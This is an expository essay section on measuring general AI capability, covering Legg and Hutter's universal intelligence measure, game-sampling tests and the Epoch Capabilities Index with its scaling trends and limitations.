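A test of one family of games can always miss abilities that those games do not need. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest possible alternative in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent π, their measure is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of [2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)]

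An environment includes everything the agent interacts with and the rules for rewarding it. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

On this measure, a chess engine would have almost no intelligence. If describing chess took 1,000 bits and the maximum reward were 1, perfect play would add at most 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, to the engine's score. An agent that could learn many simple patterns would score far higher, even if it played chess badly.

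Schaul and colleagues point out two practical problems with the measure. Nobody can calculate it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. It also ignores time, so an agent that would need a billion years to choose a move gets the same score as one that makes the same choice in a second.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this makes the measure entirely subjective, because a suitable choice of language can make almost any agent look intelligent or unintelligent. Someone therefore has to choose the weights even when the average covers every possible task.

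### Sampling from many games

Schaul and colleagues replaced all possible environments with games, which have clear scores and come to an end. They also replaced K with a quantity that a computer can calculate:

complexity = length of the game's description + log(time needed to run the game)

If the logarithm has base 2, doubling a game's running time raises its complexity as much as adding one bit to its description. A tester picks games at random, with simpler ones more likely, and averages the agent's scores. The tester can stop at any point, but more games make the average more accurate.

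The test separates learning from performance by giving each agent a fixed amount of time per game and letting it decide when to stop practising. Only the results after that count. A tester can therefore compare a program that reasons without practice with one that needs thousands of attempts. This rule also prevents a program from raising its score by playing badly at first, which it could do if the score measured improvement from early games to later ones.

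For games with one player, or with a fixed opponent such as Deep Blue, the average reward is an absolute measure. The opponent's program counts as part of the game's description, so a more complex opponent changes the game's weight. When the agents under test play each other, the researchers suggest a relative measure such as Elo, which they consider less objective. A relative measure would have all the problems with rating pools described earlier.

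The researchers also answer the objection that most randomly generated games would be pointless. They argue that every agent would fail the impossible games and every reasonable agent would solve the trivial ones, so the ranking would depend on the remaining games. This is correct, but the pointless games would make differences between agents harder to detect. If only one game in a hundred could separate two agents, and their average scores on those games differed by 40 percentage points, their overall averages would differ by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest testing games for playability beforehand or rescaling the results.

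The test also depends on the language used to describe the games. Describing noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language used for Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, but six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. Since every extra bit in a game's description halves its chance of selection, the two languages would produce very different tests.

In 2011, Schaul and colleagues thought that an agent able to play both Go and poker at a high level would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything that existed then. Schmid and colleagues later came close to that standard with *Student of Games* (2023), a single learning method that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. But it trains separately for each game, so although the method is general, unlike Stockfish, each trained player is still a specialist. Game Arena has taken a modest step towards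 testing one system on several games by adding poker and Werewolf to chess, though three games are still a very small sample.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest measure in regular use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines benchmarks instead of games. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, usually scored as a percentage, so its scores are bounded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses this method to calculate the index.

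The method treats each benchmark as an opponent. A model with capability C gets a predicted score on a benchmark with difficulty B of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − B)))

where s is the benchmark's slope. This is the same curve as the Elo formula. If s were 0.00576 for every benchmark, the equation would be exactly the formula for expected scores, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

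| | Elo rating | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Another player | A benchmark |
| Result | Points from games | Share of tasks completed |
| Steepness of the curve | The same for every pair | Different for each benchmark |
| Set by decision | The 400-point convention and one anchor | The values of two models |

The index needs two fixed values because the slopes are free parameters. If we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, all the predictions would stay the same. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the level of the scale and the size of a point.

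This means that an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in odds, so there is no single rate for converting index points to Elo points. Suppose GPT-5 scores 50% on two benchmarks, one with a slope of 0.1 and the other with a slope of 0.2. GPT-6 Astra, whose index of 167 is 17 points higher, should score about 85% on the first and 97% on the second. The same 17-point lead corresponds to 295 Elo points on the first benchmark and 591 on the second.

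The method's main advantage is that it can compare models that never took the same tests. An easy benchmark links old models to middling ones, and a harder benchmark links the middling ones to the latest, much as a chess program from 1985 can be rated against one from 2025 through a chain of other programs. In both cases, the gaps along the chain add up to a meaningful total only if every link measures the same abilities, and an easy benchmark and a hard one may not. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores 99% also reveals little about the gaps between models, just as lopsided matches reveal little about the gap between players.

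### How the index grows with compute

The highest index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

The fitting method does not use compute, so any relationship between the index and compute is an empirical finding. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. A rise of 14 to 15 points a year therefore corresponds to a nearly tenfold increase in effective compute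 each year.

If software efficiency triples each year, as they estimate, it contributes about seven of those points, and a roughly threefold increase in training compute contributes the other seven or eight. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as an alternative estimate suggests, software alone would account for the whole gain. As with chess, a straight line against the logarithm of compute does not show how much hardware contributed. It also cannot show whether capability is growing slowly, for the reasons Felten's critics gave about Elo.

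### How much one number can explain

A single index makes sense only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others, and they usually do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one common factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the scores of many publicly available models on standard benchmarks. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) put the share at 85% in another set of models.

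These figures support using a summary number, but they do not show that the models have a single underlying ability. Shoe size and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Similarly, language models differ enormously in training compute, and more compute tends to raise all their scores. Among models of similar size and date, the common factor would probably explain less of the variation in scores.

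Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a pattern in the remaining variation, a second factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from many others. The Claude models did better on tasks that require a series of actions than their general level would predict, and worse on vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index can therefore be good at different things, so the separate scores are more useful for choosing a model for one kind of work.

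### What pooling repairs and what it leaves

Pooling many tasks into one index prevents a pure specialist from scoring high. Stockfish, for example, cannot attempt most of the tasks. A model that happened to do well on one benchmark would gain little if it did poorly on the others. The index can also keep rising after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings.

Pooling benchmarks does not solve the problem that Chollet identified. Developers know which benchmarks are popular and can prepare for all of them, so a rising index could reflect broader preparation as well as a better ability to handle new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by using hidden games, but only for one type of task. Pooling can also hide severe weaknesses. KataGo's average results were superhuman, yet a weak opponent could beat it almost every time. An average over forty benchmarks could hide a similar failure in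 one of them.

Choosing the tasks still requires judgement. Suppose model A completes 90% of programming tasks and 50% of all others, while model B completes 70% of both. In a pool with eight programming benchmarks and two others, A leads by 82% to 70%. With two programming benchmarks and eight others, B leads by 70% to 58%. The index calculates its weights in a more complicated way, but a group of similar benchmarks can still influence the result, much as copies of one chess engine can distort a rating list.

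Benchmarks are also easiest to build for tasks that a computer can present and mark automatically, which favours programming and mathematics over work such as calming an upset customer or repairing a boiler. A pool of automatically marked tasks may be close to ideal for forecasting the automation of software development, but even a perfect score on all of them would be little help in predicting when a machine could do a plumber's job.
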